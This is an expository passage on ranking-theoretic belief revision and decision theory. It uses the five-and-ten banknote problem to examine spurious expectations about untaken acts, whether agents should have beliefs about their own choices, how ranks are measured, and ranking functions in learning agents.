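| Take 10 and worthless | 5 | 13 | 2 | 10 |

In both rankings, κ(take 10) is now 10. κ(worthless | take 10) is still 13 − 10 = 3 in the sound ranking, and κ(genuine | take 10) is still 14 − 10 = 4 in the spurious ranking.

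The same thing happens with any finite n. Each world where the agent takes the $10 gets the new rank "old rank − κ(take 10) + n", and "take 10" gets the new rank n. Subtracting the second from the first gives the world's new conditional rank, "old rank − κ(take 10)", which is the same as its old one. An agent can therefore become sure of taking the $5 to any finite degree without damaging its comparison of the two notes. For the same reason, becoming surer doesn't repair a spurious ranking.

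This result covers only what the agent learns about the act itself. Suppose the agent with the sound ranking looks back on its record and learns, to firmness 10, "I take the less valuable note". This proposition is true in "take 5 and genuine" and "take 10 and worthless", which keep their ranks of 0 and 5. "Take 10 and genuine" rises from 2 to 10, and "take 5 and worthless" from 3 to 11. The agent again becomes surer that it will take the $5, now to degree 5. But on the supposition that it takes the $10, it now disbelieves that the note is genuine, also to degree 5. The agent followed Spohn's rule correctly but acquired a spurious expectation, because what it learned ties its act to the state of the note.

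The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has objected to rules that hold conditional beliefs fixed in this way. Suppose the agent becomes surer of its act by reading a printout of its program, and then hears that the printout came from another machine. This should make it less sure. But if the agent thought beforehand that the printout's origin had no bearing on its act, and the printout changed only its belief about the act, then under the rule it still thinks the origin has no bearing, and the news has no effect. Huber defends ranking theory against this charge. The agent can avoid the problem here by taking what it learned to be "the printout shows a program that takes the $5", and letting its conditional ranks determine how this affects its belief about the act. The comparison of the notes is then safe only if the agent also thinks that the printout gives no evidence about whether the $10 note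 is genuine.

### Finite and infinite disbelief

Everything so far depends on κ(take 10) being finite. κ(take 10) is the smaller of the ranks of the two worlds in which the agent takes the $10, so if it is infinite, both ranks are infinite. The conditional rank of "worthless" is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, like 0/0. The sound and spurious rankings no longer differ in any way relevant to the $10 note, and Spohn's rule cannot restore the difference.

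Two conventions fill the gap. Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl proposed that every proposition should have infinite rank given an infinitely disbelieved proposition. The agent would then expect the note to be neither genuine nor worthless, which is impossible. Huber instead proposed rank 0 for every consistent proposition. The agent then has no opinion about the note or anything else that could be true or false. Even on the supposition that it takes the $10, it does not believe that it takes the $10. Both conventions complete the definition, but neither helps the agent choose a note.

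In 1988 Spohn allowed no greatest degree of disbelief, because an agent that reached it could never revise the disbelief by his rule. His ranks were ordinal numbers, which continue past the finite ones with ω, ω + 1 and so on. He thought the larger ones might represent beliefs that an agent would keep against any amount of ordinary evidence. An agent could give "take 10 and genuine" the rank ω and "take 10 and worthless" the rank ω + 3, and κ(worthless | take 10) would still be 3. Extremely firm disbelief is therefore harmless as long as there are higher ranks. In the later theory, ∞ is a rank with nothing above it, and an act that is true in no possible world has that rank by the second axiom.

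Ordinary conditioning on "take 5" has the same effect as infinite disbelief. The agent gave "take 10 and genuine" a probability of 0.009 and "take 10 and worthless" a probability of 0.001. When it conditions on "take 5", both become 0 and their nine-to-one ratio is lost. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, on which Spohn modelled his own, lets the agent update without becoming certain. If the agent lowers the probability of taking the $10 from 0.01 to 0.001, the two cases get 0.0009 and 0.0001, which preserves the ratio.

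Probabilities can also preserve the comparison between the notes, provided the agent is never certain of its act. Ranks let the agent believe outright that it will take the $5, draw every consequence of that belief, and still make the comparison.

Another proposal treats conditional probability as basic, using what philosophers call a Popper measure. The probability that the note is genuine given that the agent takes it can then be 0.9 even when the probability of taking it is 0. But Huber points out that conditioning a Popper measure produces an ordinary probability function, so the problem of dividing by zero returns. The agent can learn one thing it gave probability 0, but then has no rule for updating on another.

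### Revision and repeated revision

Spohn, in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, defines revision by a disbelieved proposition A as learning A to some positive firmness. The choice of n makes no difference to what the agent then believes. If the agent with the sound ranking learns "take 10" to firmness n, the four worlds get these ranks:

| World | New rank |
|---|---|
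| Take 10 and genuine | 0 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 3 |
| Take 5 and genuine | n |
| Take 5 and worthless | n + 3 |

For every positive n, the agent believes that it takes the $10 and that the note is genuine.

Revision defined this way satisfies all eight AGM postulates, provided that only the contradiction has infinite rank. Success holds because κ(not A) becomes n, which is positive. Consistency holds because some A-world always gets rank 0. If the agent did not already disbelieve A, the worlds with rank 0 after revision are exactly the A-worlds that had rank 0 before, which gives Inclusion and Preservation. The same reasoning, applied to the ranks given A, gives the two postulates about conjunctions.

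Preservation depends on counting any positive rank as disbelief. Spohn notes that ordinary talk of belief is vague, and that one could require a firmness above some threshold. He uses this to answer an example from Włodek Rabinowicz, in which someone believes that Paul committed a crime but stops believing it when a witness unexpectedly gives Paul an alibi. Suppose belief requires a firmness above 5. The person first believes in Paul's guilt to degree 6 and disbelieves the alibi only to degree 3, which does not count as disbelief. After they accept the alibi to degree 6, they believe in Paul's guilt only to degree 3. They have lost a belief by learning something they did not disbelieve, so Preservation fails. With the threshold at 0, they did disbelieve the alibi, so Preservation does not apply.

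A stricter threshold for belief would not help the agent with the two notes avoid spurious expectations. If belief required a firmness above 3, the agent with the sound ranking would have no opinion about the $10 note's value on the supposition that it takes the note. The other agent, whose firmness is 4, would still believe that the note is worthless.

Spohn's rule takes one ranking and returns another, so the agent can always revise again. The results satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates whenever the agent does not become less firm in A. Huber uses the rule to finish the example of Sophia, who heard a forecast of rain for two days. In his numbers, she accepts to degree 13 that she heard the forecast correctly, and her belief that forecasts are always right falls from degree 7 to degree 6. When Tuesday turns out sunny, she gives up the weaker of these two beliefs, deciding that she trusted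 forecasts too much, and again believes that Wednesday will be sunny.

The order in which information arrives also often stops mattering. Suppose the agent with the sound ranking learns "take 10" to firmness 4 and "worthless" to firmness 5. Whichever it learns first, "take 10 and worthless" ends at rank 0, "take 5 and worthless" at 4, "take 10 and genuine" at 5 and "take 5 and genuine" at 9. If it then hears that one of the two reports was wrong, it gives up "take 10", the claim about its act, because it held that claim less firmly. Under lexicographic revision it would give up whichever report came first.

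Ranks also determine what an agent should think when it supposes that it takes the $10 and then that the note is worthless. The order of worlds alone did not determine whether it should conclude that it had taken the $5 after all. In the sound ranking, "take 10 and worthless" has rank 3 after the first supposition and "take 5 and worthless" has rank n + 3, so the agent keeps supposing that it took the $10, however small n is. If the original rank of "take 10 and worthless" were 9 instead of 5, the order of the four worlds would be the same, but its rank after the first supposition would be 7. The agent would then keep the supposition only if n + 3 were more than 7, and with n below 4 it would conclude that it took the $5. An agent that is only thinking through an option can choose n as large as it needs, since a larger n makes the supposition harder to abandon without changing the agent's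 expectations about the $10 note.

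## Whether an agent should hold beliefs about its own acts

Every ranking so far has given a rank to "take 10", which treats the agent's own act as something the agent can have beliefs about. Some philosophers think a decision model should contain no such beliefs. If they are right, an agent that is still deciding never has to divide by zero, because it has no probability for taking the $10 note, not even 0. The agent's designer has to decide whether to include these beliefs before choosing any ranks.

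### No probabilities for acts

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that an adequate decision model contains no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between, except trivial conditional ones, such as the probability 1 of an act given that same act. An act is anything the model treats as wholly under the agent's control. Walking somewhere is an act in a model that ignores obstacles, but not in one that follows every step, because the agent could then doubt whether it will arrive.

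The ban spreads to any event E that the agent thinks more likely on one act than on the other, because the probabilities of E reveal the probability of the act:

P(take 10) = [P(E) − P(E | take 5)] / [P(E | take 10) − P(E | take 5)]

Agent B, one of the two uncertain agents compared earlier, gave the $10 note a 10 per cent chance of being worthless overall, 90 per cent if it took the note and about 9.2 per cent if it left it. From these figures, the formula gives P(take 10) = 0.01. To obey Spohn's thesis, agent B would have to give up its overall probability that the note is worthless. Agent A put the chance at 10 per cent whichever note it took, so for A the formula gives 0/0 and does not determine the probability of the act. A model that is consistent with the thesis and still gives "worthless" a probability must therefore treat the note's condition as independent of the act.

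### Options the agent has ruled out

Isaac Levi reaches a similar position from the idea of an option. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he argues that an agent can choose only among acts it regards as seriously possible, and that its full beliefs determine which acts those are. On this view, an agent certain that it will take the $5 has no choice. Before it can deliberate about taking the $10, it must stop being certain that it won't take it.

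With ranks, the agent can suspend judgement about its act by applying Spohn's rule with firmness 0. The four worlds, in the usual order, then have ranks 0, 3, 0 and 3 in the sound ranking, and 0, 1, 4 and 0 in the spurious one. Meeting Levi's requirement in this way reopens both acts, but it doesn't change either agent's expectations about the $10 note, so it doesn't correct a spurious one.

It is also debatable whether an agent with κ(take 10) = 2 has ruled the act out in Levi's sense. It believes it will not take the note, but a finite rank leaves the act possible. Levi notes that Spohn is unhappy with using full belief as the standard of serious possibility.

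### Bets on one's own act

Levi and Spohn both go further than banning certainty, and both argue from bets. A person's probability for an event normally shows in the odds they accept. Someone who gives a horse a two-thirds chance of winning will pay up to $10 for a bet that returns $15, or up to $4 for one that returns $6. Spohn holds that bets on one's own acts do not work like this, because the agent can make sure of winning.

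Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers that fit the two notes. Agent B expects $1 from the $10 note and $5 from the other. If offered a bet that costs $10 and returns $15 if it takes the $10 note, it accepts, because buying the bet and taking that note gives it an expected $6 rather than $5. If the bet costs $4 and returns $6, the same plan yields only $3, so it refuses. The ratio of price to return is two thirds in both cases, so no ratio separates the bets it accepts from those it refuses, and its betting does not determine a probability for the act.

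Levi combines the act and the bet into a single choice. Agent A expects $9 from the $10 note. Suppose a bet costs C dollars and returns $1 if it takes that note:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take 10 and buy the bet | 10 − C |
| Take 10 without the bet | 9 |
| Take 5 and buy the bet | 5 − C |
| Take 5 without the bet | 5 |

The first choice is best at any price below $1, so the fair price is $1. If fair prices measure probabilities, the agent is certain it will take the $10. By Levi's account of options, it then has no other option. The same reasoning applies to every choice in which one option is better than another, so rules of rational choice would never exclude an option still open to the agent. Levi thinks they must sometimes do so. He concludes that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its options, or at least none that it uses to calculate expected values.

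Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument works only if the agent is certain that it will go through with the act after buying the bet. That comes close to certainty about its own rationality, which would already rule out the irrational options. He thinks a better argument is that the offer of a bet gives the agent a new motive and so changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. He accepts that an agent therefore has no betting rates for its current options, but infers that probabilities do not always correspond to betting rates.

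Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that adds no motive for or against the act. The agent promises to trade a bet at a fixed price without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose it gives probability 0.01 to taking the $10 note, and the bet returns $100 if it does. At a price of $1, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At any other price, one of them has a negative expected value, so a cautious agent agrees only at $1. Rabinowicz admits that agents rarely know so little about what they will have to do.

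One objection to Levi is that being ready to do two things together does not imply being ready to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate unless sure of swerving. Levi replies that the agent controls both the act and the bet on it, so it has no reason to doubt that it will carry out the combination it chooses.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek challenges other steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, and even if it is, it may not yet have worked out which option is rational. Hájek also thinks that options depend on ability, so a diner who is certain that she will choose the red wine still has the white as an option if she is able to choose it. This is the better sense of "option" for judging whether an agent has made a mistake. An agent that is able to take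 a note worth $9 to it but takes $5 instead ends up $4 worse off, even if it was sure beforehand that it would take the $5.

### Probabilities that do no work

Spohn also has a simpler argument, which he calls his main one in a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*. The expected value of taking the $10 note depends on how likely the note is to be genuine if the agent takes it, not on how likely the agent is to take it. Once the agent has judged an act best, it can easily predict that it will perform that act, but the prediction adds nothing to the judgement.

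Rabinowicz answers that a useless probability may still be harmless. Starting to deliberate does not discredit good evidence the agent had yesterday about what it would choose today. Hájek adds that if these probabilities vanished when deliberation began and came back when it ended, they would change without any new evidence.

However, an agent's probabilities for its own acts can do harm if it derives its other expectations from them, because conditioning on an act with probability zero means dividing by zero. This is a good reason to keep the agent's expectations about the note independent of its prediction of what it will do, but not necessarily a reason to forbid the prediction.

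Rabinowicz suggests that probabilities for acts can even be useful, because an agent can save effort by giving less thought to unattractive options it is unlikely to take. That would be risky for an agent whose spurious expectation makes the $10 note unattractive. The agent would think it was unlikely to take the note, so it would spend little time checking the expectation.

His other suggestion concerns choices that undermine themselves. In the story Death in Damascus, a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between two towns, and Death is good at predicting where he will go. The more he leans towards one town, the more likely it is that Death is waiting there, so he starts to lean towards the other. Changes in the probabilities he assigns to his own acts would explain why he wavers. Spohn told Rabinowicz that this would be a theory of how people deliberate, which decision theory does not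 provide.

### Control and self-knowledge

These arguments rest on the thought that it is absurd to estimate the chances of something one can do or not do as one pleases. In the philosopher Huw Price's version, a deliberating agent has, from its own point of view, no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek disagrees, because the agent knows its past choices and can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. He cites the decision theorist James Joyce, who holds that an agent's will provides its own evidence, which overrides the rest. An agent with such evidence is better placed than any onlooker to predict its act.

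Yang Liu and Huw Price think much of this dispute is about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that the thesis is true if degrees of belief are defined by bets, as Frank Ramsey defined them, and that a trivial extension of the definition makes it false. In *Heart of DARCness*, they defend what they regard as the valid core of the thesis, basing it on what philosophers call transparency. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather rather than inspecting her own mind. If she is asked what she is about to do, she normally answers by deciding. Joyce rejects the thesis but allows a deliberating agent to set aside earlier evidence about its choice, which Liu and Price regard as effectively the same principle.

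Both sides can therefore accept that an agent should not treat the fact that it will perform an act as a reason to choose it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes a similar mistake when it infers the value of the other note from what it will do.

### Whether the arguments apply to ranks

The argument from bets does not apply to ranks. An agent's ranks show in how its beliefs change, so a rank of 2 implies no betting odds. Levi himself counts Spohn's ranks among the degrees of belief that are not meant for calculating expected values.

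Using reports to test the agent's beliefs raises a related difficulty. If κ(take 10) is 2, two independent, barely reliable reports that the agent will take the $10 should be enough to end its disbelief. But an agent that is still deciding can make the reports false by taking the $5, or can change its mind without hearing any reports, so the test would be a poor measure of its beliefs. This is less serious than the problem with bets, because a report doesn't pay the agent to take the $10, and the test works normally for acts the agent isn't currently deciding on.

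The argument from uselessness also applies in full to ranks, since the agent compares the notes using only conditional ranks, which need not change when the agent becomes more or less sure of its act. Spohn bans every kind of "epistemic evaluation" of the acts at issue, including ranks.

The ban also extends to other events, because their ranks can give information about the act, though less than probabilities would. In the spurious ranking, the agent disbelieves "worthless" to degree 1 but does not disbelieve it given that it takes the $10. If it did not disbelieve taking the $10, it could not disbelieve "worthless" at all, so κ(take 10) must be at least 1, though these ranks do not show that it is 2. In the sound ranking, "worthless" has rank 3 whichever note the agent takes, so we can infer nothing about the act from that rank.

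### A separate ranking for each act

In 1977 Spohn favoured a model devised by Peter Fishburn, in which the agent has one probability function over outcomes for each act and no probabilities for the acts themselves. A version with ranks would look like this:

| Supposed act | Sound: genuine | Sound: worthless | Spurious: genuine | Spurious: worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
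| Take 10 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The agent has a definite, graded expectation about the $10 note, and nothing it proves about its own act can remove that expectation. Learning "I take the less valuable note" also cannot give it a spurious expectation, because neither ranking contains propositions about which act the agent performs.

However, the design does not exclude the spurious entries. Leonard Savage's older model would, because it gives the agent a single set of beliefs about the state of the world, which hold whatever the agent does. Spohn rejected this model as too restrictive in general, since acts often influence events, but it is right for the note.

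An agent with separate rankings has to leave out what it knows about its own program. Let E be the statement "my program takes the $5". If the program determines the act, E is certain given that the agent takes the $5 and impossible given that it takes the $10. A rank for E would then also be a rank for taking the $5, so the agent can't assign a rank to either.

In one of Hájek's cases, an agent studies the code of an unidentified program, concludes that the program will take the $5, and then discovers that the code is its own. Oddly, the thesis now requires the agent to drop a conclusion that it had good reason to accept a moment earlier. Rabinowicz suggests that defenders of the thesis could divide the mind into modules, one of which keeps the prediction while another chooses without it. A programmer could build an agent this way, and it could read its own program safely, but it would not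 use what it read when choosing.

### One ranking that includes the acts

The sound and spurious rankings of the four worlds contain everything in the separate rankings, plus a rank for each act. An agent with a joint ranking can therefore recover the separate ones if every act has a finite rank.

The two additional numbers let the agent have beliefs about itself. It can read its program, become surer that it will take the $5, and plan accordingly. Its comparison of the notes is safe as long as the program gives it information only about its act.

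The design has two weaknesses for such an agent. First, the program may contain more than the fact that the agent takes the $5. If the agent reads the program as a general rule of taking the less valuable note, it can form a spurious expectation, as it did when it looked back on its record. Second, the agent must believe what it reads with only finite firmness, which is reasonable if it may have misread the code. If it treats "my program takes the $5" as a truth of logic, κ(take 10) becomes infinite and the agent can no longer compare the two acts.

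### Models of the agent's own decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, allows an agent to have beliefs about its acts but separates each act from the decision to take it. His reflexive models are causal diagrams with a node for the act, nodes for other events, and a node for the decision situation, which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the decision they lead to. The decision situation causes the act.

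The agent uses the diagram in two ways:

- To predict, it uses the whole diagram. It gives probability 1 to the decision situation it is in, and probability 0 to any act that would be irrational in that situation.
- To choose, it removes its present decision from the diagram, along with all causal influences on the act. This leaves one probability function for each act and no probabilities for the acts now at issue, as in Fishburn's model.

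The decision needs its own node because it can have effects that the act does not cause. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment does not depend on whether they drink. By noon they have no reason to drink, so it seems they cannot honestly intend to. In Spohn's model, the decision causes both the drinking and the payment. The agent removes the decision from the diagram but keeps a link between its two effects, which makes drinking the better act. This works only if the person can decide before midnight and not reconsider. Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way, but concedes that it is strange to suppose people were committed before they had thought about that problem.

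In the example of the notes, the decision affects nothing except the act, so the reduced diagram has no link between the act and whether the $10 note is genuine. If that note has a 0.9 chance of being genuine, taking it is worth $9, while taking the other note is worth $5. Taking the $5 would be irrational, so the agent has to give that act probability 0. An agent of this kind therefore cannot be sure that it will take the $5 while judging the $10 to be better. If it reads a program that takes the $5, it must doubt that it read the code correctly, that the program is its own, or that it acts rationally.

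This makes the agent's prediction depend on its evaluation, as it should. But the ratio formula can still have a zero denominator. When the agent expects to take the $10, it gives probability 0 to taking the $5, and the formula no longer determines how much money it would receive by taking the $5. Spohn's method needs such conditional probabilities, so they must either be basic or come from another source. Ranks could supply them in graded form if the agent believed firmly, but only to a finite degree, that it was in its present decision situation. Spohn's 2012 model uses probabilities throughout.

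Spohn has since kept his ban on beliefs about the acts an agent is now deciding on, but he allows agents to predict their later acts. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) considers how an agent should plan when it expects its beliefs or desires to change. Suppose an update tomorrow will make a program distrust all $10 notes. Under a rule economists call sophisticated choice, the program predicts what it will do after the update and chooses the best plan that fits this prediction. Spohn thinks the program should also judge whether the change would be for the better, and his new decision rule takes that judgment into account. The program might leave the choice until tomorrow if it expects the update to make it better at spotting forgeries, and choose today if it expects the update only to make it suspicious.

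This helps an agent that can read its own program, because it can treat a future distrust of $10 notes as a possible fault in itself rather than as evidence about the notes. But the rule starts from the agent's own assessment of the change, and Spohn says he does not know whether such assessments can be rational or irrational. An agent with a spurious expectation might therefore regard an update that would correct that expectation as a change for the worse.

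## Where the ranks come from and what can correct them

Whether the agent expects the $10 note to be genuine depends on the numbers in its ranking, and nothing so far explains why a rank should be 3 rather than 4. A sceptic could accept that some beliefs are firmer than others and still think the numbers arbitrary.

*Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn 2007) compares this charge with an older doubt about utility. Utilities with meaningful distances between them gained acceptance only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences obeying certain axioms determine them. *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn 2008) proves a similar result for ranks. It replaces preferences with the beliefs an agent still has after giving up others one by one.

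### Measuring ranks by giving up beliefs

Contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its negation. An agent that believes A gives it up by lowering the rank of every world where A is false by κ(not A), so that the least disbelieved of them reach 0. The other worlds keep their ranks. The measurement uses contraction because it leaves nothing to choose, whereas an agent that revises by A has to pick a firmness n.

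A single contraction shows which of two beliefs is firmer. If the agent with the sound ranking gives up the belief "I take the $5 and the $10 note is genuine", the ranks of the four worlds, in the usual order, change from 0, 3, 2 and 5 to 0, 1, 0 and 3. The agent still believes that the note is genuine but no longer believes that it will take the $5, so its belief about the note was firmer.

Two contractions in a row can show the distances between ranks. In the table, each agent gives up the belief "I take the $5" and then "the $10 note is genuine". The middle row is the sound ranking with "take 10 and worthless" moved from 5 to 9, which doesn't change the order of the worlds.

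| Ranking | At the start | After giving up "take 5" | After also giving up "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Same order, wider gap | 0, 3, 2, 9 | 0, 3, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Spurious | 0, 1, 6, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 0 |

The agent with the sound ranking ends with no opinion about its act or the note, while the agent with the wider gap still disbelieves that it takes a worthless $10 note. Someone could tell from these final beliefs alone that the two agents' ranks were spaced differently.

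In general, four contractions are enough to find out whether κ(A) − κ(B) is at most κ(C) − κ(D), for any four propositions that exclude one another. We can then assign numbers using the standard theory of measurement, by finding a series of propositions, each more disbelieved than the last by the same amount, and counting the steps. This fixes the whole ranking except for the unit. Doubling every rank changes none of the agent's beliefs after any contraction, just as a table keeps its length when we change from metres to feet.

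The method needs many propositions. Its proof assumes, among other things, that every proposition with a finite rank belongs to a group of at least six that have the same rank and exclude one another. The four worlds of the example are far too few to meet this condition. After every possible series of contractions, an agent with the ranks 0, 4, 2 and 6 would have the same beliefs as the agent with the sound ranking. The difference between a rank of 3 and a rank of 4 therefore means something only in comparison with the agent's other beliefs.

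The order in which an agent gives up two beliefs can also matter, but Spohn shows that it does only if each belief is a reason for the other. The agent with the spurious ranking ends with ranks of 0, 1, 4 and 0 if it gives up "take 5" first, but 0, 0, 5 and 0 if it gives up "genuine" first. With the sound ranking, both orders lead to 0, 0, 0 and 0. An observer could therefore detect the link between act and note without seeing any ranks.

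All this answers the objection that ranks are meaningless, but it doesn't show which ranks an agent ought to have. The method measures a spurious ranking as well as a sound one. The theorem in Huber (2007), *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, has the same limit. It shows that degrees of entrenchment produce consistent and deductively closed beliefs exactly when they obey the ranking axioms. This is a reason to obey the axioms, but it doesn't favor the sound ranking, because both rankings obey them.

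### Deriving ranks from rules

A designer might derive sensible ranks for an agent from the orders of magnitude of its probabilities. This doesn't help an agent that already assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, because a probability of 0 becomes an infinite rank.

*Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) derives ranks from default rules, which are rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds normally fly". A rule "if A, then normally B" requires κ(A and B) to be lower than κ(A and not B). Many rankings usually satisfy a given set of rules, so Goldszmidt and Pearl choose the one that gives every world the lowest rank the rules permit. Exactly one such ranking exists if the rules are consistent.

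Two rules are enough for a first attempt at the notes:

1. Normally, I take the $5.
2. Normally, the $10 note is genuine.

The procedure first gives each rule a priority. A rule gets priority 0 if it applies and holds in some world where no rule is violated. Both rules apply and hold in the world "take 5 and genuine", which violates neither, so both get priority 0. A world that violates no rule then gets rank 0, and any other world gets 1 plus the highest priority among the rules it violates.

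This gives the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 1. On the supposition that the agent takes the $10, "genuine" and "worthless" both have rank 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent has no opinion about the note. Goldszmidt and Pearl describe the same weakness with penguins. Given that birds normally fly and have wings, and that penguins are birds that normally do not fly, their method does not support the conclusion that penguins have wings, because one exception makes penguins abnormal birds in every respect. Similarly, taking the $10 counts as so abnormal that the agent's usual expectations about banknotes no longer apply.

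Rules can also have strengths. A rule of strength s requires its exceptions to rank at least s + 1 above the least disbelieved case to which it applies. With strength 1 for the rule about the act and 2 for the rule about the note, the ranks become 0, 3, 2 and 3. The agent now believes to degree 3 that the note is genuine, but expects a genuine note if it takes the $10 only to degree 1. If the rule about the act had strength 9, the ranks would be 0, 3, 10 and 10, and the agent would no longer expect a genuine note if it took the $10. An agent whose ranks are set this way loses its expectations about the alternative as it becomes surer of its act. Spohn's rule for learning avoids this.

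The trouble comes from counting only the most serious violation. Goldszmidt and Pearl discuss an alternative, based on maximum entropy, that adds up the weights of all the rules a world violates.

| World | Rules violated | Most serious violation, no strengths | Most serious violation, strengths 1 and 2 | Sum, weights 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take 5 and worthless | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
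| Take 10 and genuine | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last column is the sound ranking. Adding requires weights, and finding them under maximum entropy is NP-hard even for rules of a simple logical form, so no known method is fast on all large sets of rules.

The c-representations of the computer scientist Gabriele Kern-Isberner also add up penalties for violated rules, unlike Goldszmidt and Pearl's minimal ranking. They also form a family of rankings instead of a single one, because the penalties can be any numbers that make the ranking satisfy every rule. If the rule about the act has penalty a and the rule about the note has penalty b, both positive, the four ranks are 0, b, a and a + b. Supposing that it takes the $10, the agent disbelieves "worthless" to degree (a + b) − a = b. Every c-representation of these two rules therefore preserves the agent's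 opinion of the note, however sure the agent is of its act.

Rules can produce a spurious ranking too. Suppose someone adds a third:

3. If I take the $10, it is normally worthless.

No world can satisfy rule 3's condition and conclusion without violating the other two rules. The procedure therefore gives rules 1 and 2 priority 0, sets them aside, and gives rule 3 priority 1. Goldszmidt and Pearl prove that a more specific rule always overrides a general one that conflicts with it, whatever their strengths. This handles penguins correctly, but it also lets one groundless rule about a rejected act override a well-founded rule about banknotes. Adding up violations instead, with weights 1, 1 and 5 for the three rules, gives ranks of 0, 1, 6 and 2, which is the spurious ranking. A designer who reads the list of rules can still see which one to remove.

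### Acts that have no bearing on the note

The sums work because they treat the act and the state of the note as independent. For ranks, independence means that

κ(act and state) = κ(act) + κ(state)

for every act and every state on which the acts have no bearing. If an act has a finite rank, this is the same as κ(state | act) = κ(state), so the agent thinks the same of the note whichever act it supposes.

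| World | Sound: sum required | Sound: actual rank | Spurious: sum required | Spurious: actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Take 5 and worthless | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Take 10 and genuine | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 6 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |

The sound ranking meets the condition in all four worlds, and the spurious ranking fails it in the two where the agent takes the $10. A designer could repair the spurious ranking by keeping its ranks for the acts and for the states of the note, and replacing the rank of each world with the sum of those ranks. The agent would then expect that if it took the $10 note, the note would be genuine. It would expect this to degree 1, as firmly as it already believes that the note is genuine.

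The ranking axioms don't require independence, so it needs a separate justification. The maximum entropy approach treats properties as independent by convention unless some rule connects them. This is a reasonable default, but a missing rule may only mean that nobody thought of the connection. Knowing how the two things come about gives better support for independence. Whoever printed the note did so before the agent saw it, so picking it up does not change how it was printed.

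The independence condition fails for a note with a dye capsule that bursts when someone lifts it. The agent may firmly believe that the note is clean, and be right as long as nobody touches it, but it should not expect the note to be clean after picking it up. Independence also fails if the state of the note influences the act. An agent that avoids notes smelling of fresh ink has some reason to think that any note it takes is genuine. Whether it should use that reason in choosing depends on the kind of supposition it makes, and causal networks of ranks help distinguish the possibilities.

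The result also depends on how the designer describes the states, as with Parikh's axiom. If the designer treated the act as independent of "I take the less valuable note", the spurious expectation would return, and the equation does not determine which description to use.

### No data from an act never taken

An agent with the spurious ranking never takes the $10 note, so its own choices give it no evidence against its expectation. It can still learn about the note from other sources, such as a cashier who tests it. If it learns "genuine" to firmness n, the ranks 0, 1, 6 and 2 become 0, n, 6 and n + 1. On the supposition that it takes the $10, it now expects a genuine note only if n + 1 is more than 6. So it must accept the cashier's report to a firmness of at least 6, even though it already believed the note was genuine. A report from a less trusted cashier would make it surer that the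 note is genuine but would not change its choice.

Expectations that a system learns can have the same fault. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent whose expectations come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs bet on them. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10. The agent takes the $5 instead, so the bet is void, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. Its bets about taking the $5 are accurate, so it loses nothing on those either.

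In the discussion of the post, a reader suggests giving extra money to traders who bet on every act, so that the market's probability for any act never gets too low. The reply is that this would not make the bad trader lose, because its bets are settled only if the agent occasionally takes the $10.

### Ranking functions in learning agents

Klaus Häming and Gabriele Peters have put ranking functions into agents that learn by trial and error. The agent in their *Improved Revision of Ranking Functions for the Generalization of Belief* has two levels. The lower level uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. The agent extracts conditionals of the form "in this state, this action is best" from the table and uses them to revise a ranking function, which then limits the actions the agent may choose.

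The existing rule for revising by a conditional "if S, then A" has a fault. Among the worlds where S is true, it only ensures that the least disbelieved world with A false becomes more disbelieved than the least disbelieved world with A true. Suppose a variable can be 1, 2 or 3, and an agent learns that in a certain situation the value is not 1, and then that it is not 2. Under the existing rule, the agent can end up believing that the value is 1. A new rule makes every world where S is true and A is false more disbelieved than every world where both are true. The agent then correctly concludes that the value is 3.

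Häming and Peters compared the rules in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The goal was worth 100 points, a step towards it 0.5, a fall −10 and any other step −1. Learning lasted 300 episodes of at most 100 steps, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs for the agents with ranks and 2,000 for plain Q-learning. The new rule clearly did better than the old one. The old rule did worse than plain Q-learning, and its results seemed to deteriorate over time. Häming and Peters suspect that harmful conditionals had accumulated in the ranking, but they did not investigate this.

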